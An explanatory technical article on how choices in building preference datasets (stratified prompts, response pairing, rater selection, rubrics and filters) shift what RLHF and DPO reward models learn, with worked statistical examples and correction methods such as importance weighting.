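# How the sampling design of preference datasets changes what AI models learn, and how to correct for it

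## Preference data and the sampling choices behind it

A preference dataset records comparisons between language model responses. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers use these datasets late in a chatbot's training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions. Comparisons suit this stage because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

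The entries in a preference dataset are seldom a random sample of what users ask. Its builders decide how many programming questions to include, which models write the responses, who rates them, and which finished comparisons to discard. These decisions make up the sampling design. Once trained, the chatbot receives prompts in the proportions its users send them, which is called the natural distribution. The dataset can differ greatly from this distribution, and the consequences depend on which decision caused the difference.

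### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the rater's choice form one preference pair.

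To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an unobserved score $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 88% when it scores 2 points higher. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, so comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms.

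A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a layer that produces a single number. They then minimize the loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ the other. A pair contributes little to the loss when the preferred response has a much higher score, and a lot when the order is wrong. Every pair carries the same factor $1/n$. A topic that fills a quarter of the dataset therefore supplies a quarter of the terms, however rare it is among users, which is how the design can change the learned scores.

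In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the training of the chatbot. The chatbot is a policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

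The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that score well because of errors in the reward model. The distribution of prompts, $\mu$, is also chosen by developers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For a given score function, the best policy has a closed form:

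$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

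$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues point out that it still relies on a single score per response and on the Bradley-Terry link between scores and choices.

### The dataset as a product of distributions

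In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a preference dataset is the product of three distributions: one for prompts, one for the responses to a prompt, and one for the label. Actual collections also involve a choice of rater and a decision to keep or discard the finished case. Writing $a$ for the rater and $c$ for the label, the full product is

$$p_{\mathrm{data}}(x,y_1,y_2,a,c)=\frac{1}{K}\;\mu(x)\;\nu(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\rho(a\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;p(c\mid x,y_1,y_2,a)\;k(x,y_1,y_2,a,c).$$

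Here $\nu$ is the distribution of response pairs, $\rho$ is the distribution of raters, $k$ is the chance that the case is kept, and $K$ is the overall share of cases kept.

Suppose a company wants 10,000 preference pairs for a general chatbot. It sorts prompts into four groups, called strata, and collects 2,500 pairs from each.

| Stratum | Natural share | Pairs in a random sample | Pairs in the balanced dataset |
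|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and advice | 60% | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Writing | 25% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Programming | 14% | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Personal crisis | 1% | 100 | 2,500 |

The table's numbers are invented, but the skew is realistic. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. Crisis messages are rarer than in the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

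The company replaced the natural $\mu$ with its own when it fixed each stratum at 25%. Crisis prompts now occur 25 times as often as in traffic, and everyday questions less than half as often. Published datasets are also uneven across tasks. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, sorted the prompts of open DPO datasets by task. In the four datasets that are not purely about code, information seeking made up 37% to 51% of the prompts and mathematics up to 29%, while editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning made up 2% to 6% each.

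The company must next choose which responses to pair. It might sample several answers to each prompt and pair the best with the worst, as the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a family of Japanese models. The dataset would then rarely compare two decent cover letters, although a user could well have to choose between them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs to train its reward model, some of which matched a bad response from a stronger model with a good one from a weaker model. To get the bad response, the developers could give the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. They wanted to keep the responses in each pair from being too easy to tell apart.

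The company also chooses who rates the responses. It may send crisis prompts to clinicians and everything else to whoever volunteers. Volunteers can be unrepresentative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset from more than 13,000 volunteers, whose median age was 26 and of whom 89.1% identified as male. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose developers instead recruited in five countries, ran a second wave for groups that the first had missed, and marked out subsets with balanced age, gender and ethnicity, totaling 2,215 people.

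Even with prompts, responses and raters fixed, the labels depend on the instructions. For LLM-jp-4, a single AI judge scored all the responses, using a safety rubric for safety data and a helpfulness rubric for most of the rest. If the company uses a safety rubric for its crisis stratum, a long, detailed answer may lose even though it would have won under a helpfulness rubric. Labels also vary with the judge. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs in those same four datasets with an independent reward model, and its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of cases.

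The last choice is which comparisons to keep. Many developers drop ties, which can be numerous. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in its experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, though they make up 26.32% of the annotations. Other developers filter by difficulty. For part of the training data in *PaTaRM* (2025), a model judged each pair eight times, and the developers kept the pair only if between one and six of the judgments were correct.

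Such filters can undo the balance the designer set. Say raters call a tie on 40% of the writing pairs, 10% of the programming pairs and 20% of the others. Dropping ties leaves 7,750 pairs, of which 29% concern programming and 19% writing. A dataset card that reports "25% each" would describe the prompts the company sent out rather than those left in the data.

### Why designers balance

The oldest reason to oversample is to measure small groups more precisely. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a survey that reached 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254, close to their share of the population but too few for detailed analysis. The next survey deliberately reached 543 out of 2,245, which by the usual square-root rule cuts the sampling error for that group by about a quarter. Pollsters then weight the group back to its true share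 when they report on the whole population.

The gain is larger in the chatbot example. With 100 crisis pairs, an estimate of how often raters prefer one kind of answer has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true rate is near one half. Using 2,500 pairs lowers the standard error to 1 point, but raises it for everyday questions from 0.65 points to 1. At the rate OpenAI reports, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thinking, so the company does not rely on ordinary traffic alone to measure how its models behave in such cases.

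Equal group sizes also make comparisons between groups more precise, because most of the error in an estimated difference comes from the smaller group. In the random sample, the difference between crisis and everyday prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 6,000 everyday pairs do little to reduce it. In the balanced dataset, the standard error is 1.4 points.

When developers balance training data, they usually do it for coverage, because a model learns little about a skill that hardly appears in the data. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, balanced their data for this reason when they built ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge how well a chatbot calls external software tools. They gathered roughly 119,000 conversation segments from seven datasets, with half coming from the largest dataset and 1.5% from the smallest. Five language models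 answered each segment, and a rule-based score from 0 to 1 measured how closely each answer matched the known correct tool call. The team discarded segments that every model or no model got right, and paired answers with different scores.

From this pool they selected 30,000 pairs. They grouped candidates by source dataset and by the score gap between the two answers, in ten bins of width 0.1. They included the smallest groups whole and split the remaining quota evenly among the larger ones, taking the most complex tasks first within each group. A model trained on the result reached 71.87% weighted accuracy on the team's own benchmark, against 67.24% for one trained on 30,000 randomly sampled pairs. The random sample also had less complex tasks, averaging 4.43 on the team's scale against 5.83 for the selected pairs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of balance from that of complexity.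 The benchmark is a curated set of hard cases, so a gain there may not carry over to ordinary use.

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on 15 preference dimensions, such as accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance, by introducing them gradually. An AI model marked which dimensions each candidate prompt could usefully test, since a mathematics question, for example, has little to do with ethics. The team then drew a stratified sample of 20,000 prompts, with a similar number relevant to each dimension, reasoning that common requests crowd out rare ones in a random draw. The prompts are used for reinforcement learning and have no response pairs or preference labels, so the sampling changes $\mu$ in the RLHF objective. The experiments test how STAGE orders, admits and weights the dimensions, but they don't show how much the stratified sampling contributed.

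### Which kind of shift each choice produces

Statisticians classify a mismatch between training data and deployment by what changes and what stays the same. Let $X=(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the text that a reward model receives and $c$ the label. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(c\mid X)$ stays the same. The company causes covariate shift when it sets its strata to 25% or pairs best answers with worst ones, provided that raters would judge any given pair as before. Changes to the prompt and response-pair factors are covariate shifts, and so are changes to retention when the rule depends only on the text. For example, the LLM-jp-4 developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

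Changing the raters is more of a problem, because a reward model usually receives no information about who gave each label. If raters under 30 prefer a casual reply 70% of the time and older raters prefer it 40% of the time, an even mix prefers it 55% of the time. If 80% of the raters are under 30, the figure rises to 64%, even though neither group's preferences have changed. This change in $P(c\mid X)$ is a conditional shift. Giving the judge a new rubric has the same effect through the label factor.

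Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give a medical parallel in which a model predicts the size of a tumor from a scan. Discarding noisy scans doesn't change the relation between image and tumor, but leaving out patients who received a low dose of contrast agent does, because the dose affects the image and is not an input to the model. In preference data, the rater corresponds to the dose. If the model receives the rater's relevant characteristics as an input, a change in the mix of raters becomes a covariate shift again.

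Under label shift, by contrast, the frequency of the classes, $P(c)$, changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid c)$, stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes rarer through prevention while its clinical signs stay the same. In preference data, "first response preferred" is a poor choice of class because the order of the responses is arbitrary, and Li and colleagues swapped it at random in half their queries. But other classes have a natural frequency. Suppose that raters preferred the response that recommends professional help in 2,250 of the 2,500 crisis pairs. If the company keeps all 250 exceptions and a random 250 of the rest, it changes the class shares from 90/10 to 50/50 by intervening in retention, with $k$ depending only on the class.

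Selection on the outcome is the general case, in which the chance of keeping a pair depends on the label and possibly on the text as well. Zadrozny, in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the problem into machine learning from econometrics. Bayes' rule shows what it does to the odds of the two labels, if retention does not also depend on the rater:

$$\frac{P(c=1\mid X,\text{kept})}{P(c=2\mid X,\text{kept})}=\frac{P(c=1\mid X)}{P(c=2\mid X)}\cdot\frac{k(X,1)}{k(X,2)}.$$

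If the retention rule ignores the label, the last fraction equals one and only the mix of inputs changes. Otherwise the data give a distorted picture of how often people prefer each response. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in a pair, and an AI judge prefers it too. If the company keeps every human label that agrees with the judge and a quarter of those that disagree, the odds in favor of the first response rise from 1.5 to 6, and about 86% of the retained labels favor it.

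One dataset can contain several of these shifts. The company's balanced prompts produce a covariate shift, and its agreement filter selects on the outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies a related combination, in which inputs change in frequency and outcomes are visible only for selected cases. Its method assumes that selection depends only on recorded variables. To rely on that assumption, a company has to log the stratum, the rater, the judge's scores and the discarded pairs while it builds the dataset, because the remaining pairs do not show what the filter removed.

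## Defining the deployment distribution and measuring the gap

The company with four balanced strata knows that its dataset differs from its traffic, but before measuring the difference it has to choose the distribution it wants the model to serve well. Each stratum's share of traffic depends on whether the company counts conversations or users, and the company may have reasons to choose a distribution that matches neither count.

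### Choosing the target

Suppose 10% of the company's users send 60% of its conversations. Programming makes up 20% of these heavy users' conversations and 5% of everyone else's. If every conversation counts equally, the programming share is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, as in the earlier table. If every user counts equally, it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. In general, if user $u$ sends $n_u$ of the $N$ conversations and has prompt distribution $\mu_u$, the two targets for $U$ users are

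$$\mu_{\mathrm{conv}}(x)=\sum_u \frac{n_u}{N}\,\mu_u(x),\qquad \mu_{\mathrm{user}}(x)=\frac{1}{U}\sum_u \mu_u(x).$$

Heavy and light users differ in what they ask about. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on 1 to 10 days and 8.9% among those active on 26 days or more. Travel made up 3.2% in the first group and 1.2% in the second.

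Counting conversations suits a company that wants the average answer to be good. Counting users instead gives more weight to people who come rarely, and it stops one customer's script from dominating the target with thousands of similar prompts. Published usage figures differ in their unit, so a company that borrows its target shares from them has to check which one they use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts each user once, under the language of most of their messages, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports shares of messages.

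A target distribution also needs to specify a time period and a product. Over six months of 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed little and that new users with different habits drove the trend, so prompts from recent new users may predict next year's prompts better than the whole log does. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026), which excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, probably underrepresents business and technical use.

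The company may also want to weight cases by the harm an error would do, because under natural shares a model that fails every crisis prompt loses only one percentage point of average accuracy. If stratum $s$ has natural share $q_s$, error rate $e_s$ and harm per error $h_s$, the expected harm per conversation is $\sum_s q_s h_s e_s$, so each stratum's share of the target is proportional to $q_s h_s$. If an error on a crisis prompt does 50 times as much harm as any other error, crisis prompts make up 34% of the target instead of 1%.

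The same formula also gives the relative harm of errors that a sampling design assumes. Equal shares of 25% match a harm-weighted target only if, compared with an error on an everyday question, an error is 60 times as bad on a crisis prompt, 4.3 times as bad on a programming prompt, and 2.4 times as bad on a writing prompt. A company that treats its balanced dataset as the target implicitly accepts those ratios.

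However, harm ratios are judgments, and reasonable people could differ on them by a factor of ten. A large weight on crisis prompts might also teach the model to answer a complaint about a bad day with a hotline number. One compromise is to keep natural shares for the overall target and set a separate minimum standard for crisis prompts. The company can still measure a group precisely without changing the target, by oversampling that group and weighting the results back to its share of the target, as pollsters do.

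### What to record at collection

To make later corrections possible, the company should record the following for every case, including those it discards.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stratum | The label, and the rule or classifier version that assigned it |
| Inclusion probability | The chance of selection at each stage |
| User and time | A pseudonymous identifier and a timestamp |
| Source models | The exact version and sampling settings behind each response |
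| Order | Which response the rater saw first, and how the file stores the pair |
| Rater | An identifier, relevant attributes such as age or expertise, and the instructions |
| Filters | Each rule, the scores it used, and the cases it removed |

Inclusion probabilities are easy to record during sampling but hard to reconstruct afterward. If the company drew its 2,500 crisis prompts at random from 10,000 in its logs, each had a 25% chance of selection. If it drew its 2,500 everyday prompts at random from 600,000, each had a 0.42% chance. If a later step samples at random again, its selection probability multiplies these figures. Li and colleagues instead ranked tasks by complexity within each large group and took the most complex first, so simpler tasks below the cutoff had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot restore a kind of case that is absent from the data.

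Missing metadata limits how researchers can correct their results, as two public collections of chatbot conversations show. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect their transcripts. *RAW* (2026) compares WildChat's records with those of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no timestamps, user identifiers or sampling settings. Researchers therefore cannot adjust LMSYS-Chat-1M results for the date or for several conversations coming from one person. They can make both adjustments with WildChat because it has timestamps and hashed IP addresses. In one group of WildChat conversations, 76% came from repeat users, and adjusting for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large. That group gave only as much precision as a sample of independent conversations about one forty-third its size.

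The order of responses matters for a similar reason. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025), which presents a toolkit for finding which traits preference data reward, reports that 77% of the labels in MultiPref favor the second stored response. Without a record of the order in which raters saw the responses, an analyst cannot tell whether raters tended to choose the second one or whether the pattern comes from how the file was sorted.

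### Comparing shares and estimating density ratios

The simplest measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between each stratum's share of the dataset and its share of natural traffic. For the company's dataset, this is 35%, so 35% of the pairs would have to move to another stratum to match natural traffic.

The comparison is valid only if the dataset and the traffic are sorted into the same categories. Djuhera and colleagues count requests for detailed explanations and summaries as information seeking, whereas Chatterji and colleagues separate "Seeking Information" from "Practical Guidance", so the share of information seeking in open DPO datasets can't be compared directly with the share in ChatGPT traffic. The company should run the same classifier on its dataset and its traffic.

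It should also check that classifier by hand. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) used a language model to find story requests in WildChat, and the model flagged 10.8% of the prompts examined. In a hand-labeled sample, it found every story request, but only 78% of the prompts it flagged were story requests. If those rates hold for all the prompts examined, the true share is about 8.4%.

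How the hand-checked sample is drawn also affects the measured agreement. Hicke and Tomlinson used a stratified sample to test a model that judged whether users had completed their tasks. One annotator agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. Reweighting the sample to match the natural frequency of the model's labels raised these estimates to 72% and 81%, respectively.

Stratum shares miss differences within a stratum, such as longer programming questions. A classifier trained to tell deployment prompts from training prompts can detect these. Let $s(x)$ be its estimated probability that prompt $x$ came from deployment, after training on $n_{\mathrm{dep}}$ deployment prompts and $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ training prompts. By Bayes' rule, its odds give the density ratio:

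$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{dep}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)}=\frac{n_{\mathrm{tr}}}{n_{\mathrm{dep}}}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}.$$

Suppose the company uses 10,000 training prompts and 40,000 prompts from its traffic. If the classifier gives an everyday question a 90.6% chance of coming from deployment, the odds are 9.6. Multiplying the odds by one quarter, the ratio of training prompts to traffic prompts, gives 2.4, which matches the ratio of the stratum shares (60% to 25%). Later corrections use this result as the importance weight.

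The classifier also measures the overall gap, as the probability that it ranks a random deployment prompt above a random training prompt, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% means the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A classifier given only the company's strata would reach about 74%.

These ratios need some care:

- The company should score each prompt with a classifier that did not train on it, and check that the ratios average about 1 over the training set.
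- The probabilities must be accurate near 0 and 1. Raising $s(x)$ from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the ratio by ten.
- The classifier may rely on irrelevant clues, such as a date or a placeholder for a removed name. It will then report a large gap even if people ask the same things.
- Where deployment prompts have no counterpart in the training data, the true ratio is infinite and the company needs new data.

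The ratio also covers prompts alone. It cannot detect that the raters or their instructions have changed.

### How much real prompts shift

Natural traffic also varies between periods and groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this variation with a framework called LENS. They took English prompts from WildChat and split them in three ways:

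- twelve equal-sized periods from April 2023 to May 2024;
- eight groups of users, defined by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day;
- nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 combinations of a training source and a different test source. For each one, GPT-4o compared two models' answers to 100 test prompts. One model was trained on the training source and the other, a matched model, on data from the test source. This comparison was run with each of three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

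The shift was measured with MAUVE, which groups texts by meaning and compares how often each group occurs in two collections. Scores range from near 0 for collections with little overlap to near 1 for similar ones. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differs | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
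| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Within the time comparisons, the shift and the losses both tended to grow with the age of the training data. Across the three kinds of split, however, MAUVE predicted the losses poorly. Prompts were most similar between user groups, yet the shifted model lost almost as often there as it did across regions. The time comparison was also milder by design, because the matched model trained on earlier periods too.

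Losses near 88% are surprisingly high for two models that share a base and learn from similar answers. Near-duplicate prompts may explain part of them. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept test prompts out of the training data, but a random split can still put variations of one user's template in both the training and test sets, which would help the matched model. They noticed such templates among high-volume users. The models also learned by imitating recorded answers, so the experiment shows that the source of prompts can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for preference training.

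### Who is missing from public logs

Researchers often use WildChat as a stand-in for production traffic, but its users are unusual. The service was free and required no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits. The users are anonymous, so researchers cannot check this.

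Hicke and Tomlinson found that even WildChat's least active users resembled Copilot's heavy users. Among people active on 1 to 10 days, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat, compared with 5.1% in Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% compared with 3.5%, and travel 0.6% compared with 3.2%. Later WildChat data contain bursts of templated prompts that look like automated use, so the comparison uses only data from before September 2024. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since it belongs to a search engine and the study covered only its English interface.

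Some people and topics are missing altogether. Anyone with a confidential document or an embarrassing medical question has good reason to avoid a service that collects conversations for research. The largest public release also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), and a company may need those for a safety stratum. However, Deshmukh and colleagues found that many of the prompts labeled non-toxic are sexually explicit, so the filter is far from complete.

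Giving each user equal weight is also difficult with these data. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical story prompts under different hashed IP addresses, probably because one person had switched networks. A company whose users have accounts can identify them more reliably, and its own logs are the natural source for its target distribution.

### Different sources reward different traits

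Two datasets with similar prompts can still teach different preferences. To compare what datasets reward, Findeis and colleagues had an AI model mark which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as politeness, and checked how often that response had won. They summarize the result as

$$\text{strength}=(2A-1)\times R,$$

where $A$ is the share of wins for the response with more of the trait, and $R$ is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses. Positive values mean that the dataset rewards the trait.

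Politeness scored 0.15 in PRISM, which concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics, and 0.14 in MultiPref. It scored about 0 in data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where volunteers compare models. Separating the two parts of the score gives a clearer picture:

| Response with more of the trait | Wins in PRISM | Wins in MultiPref | Wins in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 63% | 71% | 51% |
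| Less harmful | 69% | 67% | 34% |
| Refuses to answer | 34% | 59% | 13% |

The last two traits distinguish the responses in only 5% to 16% of pairs, so they have little effect on the overall score. They could matter a great deal in the company's crisis stratum, where refusals and harmful answers are the main concern.

The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so these figures do not identify the cause. MultiPref helps isolate the effect of the raters, because experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs. The largest difference between these judges on any trait was 0.08, for longer responses, where the strength ranged from 0.30 with one set of expert labels to 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. The politeness gap between MultiPref and Chatbot Arena is 0.14, so expertise alone probably does not explain it. Differences in prompts and responses may contribute, as may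 other differences between paid annotators and volunteers.

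## When the sampling design changes what a reward model learns

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model can represent their true scores, the company's balanced dataset and a random sample of its traffic lead to the same scores, given enough data, even if the two datasets differ greatly. Real raters and models meet these conditions only approximately, so the sampling design can affect which response scores highest.

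### Why any design works in the ideal case

Let $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the true probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $d$ describe how often the dataset compares each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data the Bradley-Terry loss equals

$$L(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

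where $C$ does not depend on the scores. Each KL term is a penalty for predicting the wrong probability on one pair, and it is zero when the prediction is right. As long as the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels, the design affects only how much each penalty counts. If some set of scores makes every penalty zero, those scores minimize the loss under any weights.

A reward model can learn how two responses rank without a direct comparison if other comparisons connect them. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the two score differences add up to the difference between A and C. If they compare only A with B and C with D, adding the same constant to the scores of A and B leaves the predictions for those two pairs unchanged, so the data cannot show whether A is better than C. A neural network will still score all four responses by analogy with others, but the raters have not confirmed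 the ranking of A against C.

The design does affect precision. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the extra loss on the target distribution is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$. Here $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information of the training and target distributions, which measures how much one case reveals about the model's parameters. The paper also proves that no other method, including weighting, can improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor in this setting.

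In a simple case, the reward model has one parameter per stratum and every pair is equally informative. The trace is then $\sum_s q_s/p_s$, where $q_s$ is a stratum's natural share and $p_s$ its share of the dataset.

| Design | Everyday | Writing | Programming | Crisis | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60% | 25% | 14% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Shares proportional to $\sqrt{q_s}$ | 44% | 29% | 21% | 6% | 3.1 |
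| Mostly crisis | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 9.9 |

Balancing doesn't change average precision here, because the gain on crisis prompts exactly offsets the loss on the others. The best design oversamples rare strata only moderately. The mostly-crisis design needs about 2.5 times as many pairs as the balanced one to reach the same average precision.

### McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives

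Economists who model choices among many options faced a similar problem. Someone looking for a home may have thousands of options, so researchers often keep the chosen home and a small sample of the rest. In 1978 Daniel McFadden proved that a simple correction makes the estimates consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the data grow. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out its derivation from Bayes' rule. If $V_j$ is the value of option $j$, $D$ is the sampled set, and $\pi(D\mid j)$ is the probability of drawing that set when the person has chosen $j$, then

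$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{e^{V_i+\ln\pi(D\mid i)}}{\sum_{j\in D}e^{V_j+\ln\pi(D\mid j)}}.$$

The correction cancels when $\pi(D\mid j)$ is the same for every option in the set. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example with ten options, where the researcher keeps the chosen one and draws two of the other nine at random. Any set of three has a 1/36 probability of being drawn, whichever of its members the person chose, so the researcher can ignore the sampling.

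Bradley-Terry is the same model with two options. For a preference pair, the correction to the score difference is $\ln\frac{k(X,1)}{k(X,2)}$, the logarithm of the retention ratio in the earlier formula for selection on the outcome. It is zero if the company keeps the pair regardless of the rater's answer, no matter how often it selects pairs of that kind. Guevara notes that the correction is needed unless it is the same for every option in the set. The company's agreement filter, which discards three quarters of the labels that disagree with an AI judge, adds $\ln 4=1.39$ to the score difference in favor of the judge's choice.

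Using the same judge scores to choose pairs and to label them can exaggerate how consistently the better response is preferred. Suppose the scores are noisy and the company keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1. If two responses have a true difference of 1, and the noise in the measured difference is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better response scores higher with odds of 5.3 to 1 over all measurements, but 22 to 1 among those that pass the filter. The company can avoid this exaggeration by labeling the selected pairs with fresh scores.

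Pukdee and colleagues describe a case where the design determines the scores completely. If one generator writes all the preferred responses and a second independently writes all the rejected ones, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly with the score $r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the first and second generators' probabilities of writing the response. If a stock phrase appears in 20% of the first generator's responses and 5% of the second's, it raises the score by 1.39, other things being equal, even if people don't care about it.

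### When the reward model is too simple

Covariate shift has a lasting effect when the model is misspecified, as Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the example of fitting a linear model to a quadratic function. If $y=x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has slope 1, but if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. More data from the first range will not bring the first line closer to the second line.

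The company could run into this problem with answer length. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers 70% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 30% of the time on crisis prompts. Under any sampling design, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt learns a bonus of 0.85 for the longer answer on ordinary prompts and a penalty of 0.85 on crisis prompts. If a model has a single length bonus for all prompts, that bonus depends on the share of crisis prompts in the data. In natural traffic, raters prefer the longer answer 69.6% of the time, which gives a bonus of 0.83. In the balanced dataset, they prefer it 60% of the time, and the bonus falls to 0.41.

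Multiplying each pair's loss by its importance weight restores the bonus of 0.83, given enough data. Ge and colleagues prove that weighting is the best approach in certain worst cases of misspecification, if the weights are bounded. But when the model is well specified, weighting needs more data than ordinary training. The company can test whether its sampling design is affecting the scores by training with and without weights. If the scores differ by more than random variation would explain, the model is probably misspecified or the data too limited for the design to be harmless.

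Weighting also leaves the crude model rewarding long answers to people in crisis, since it moves the errors to the rare prompts. A model that could distinguish those prompts from the rest would remove the errors.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, describes a more extreme failure. If a reward model is linear in fixed features of the text, the fitted model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and more numerous kinds of comparison influence it more.

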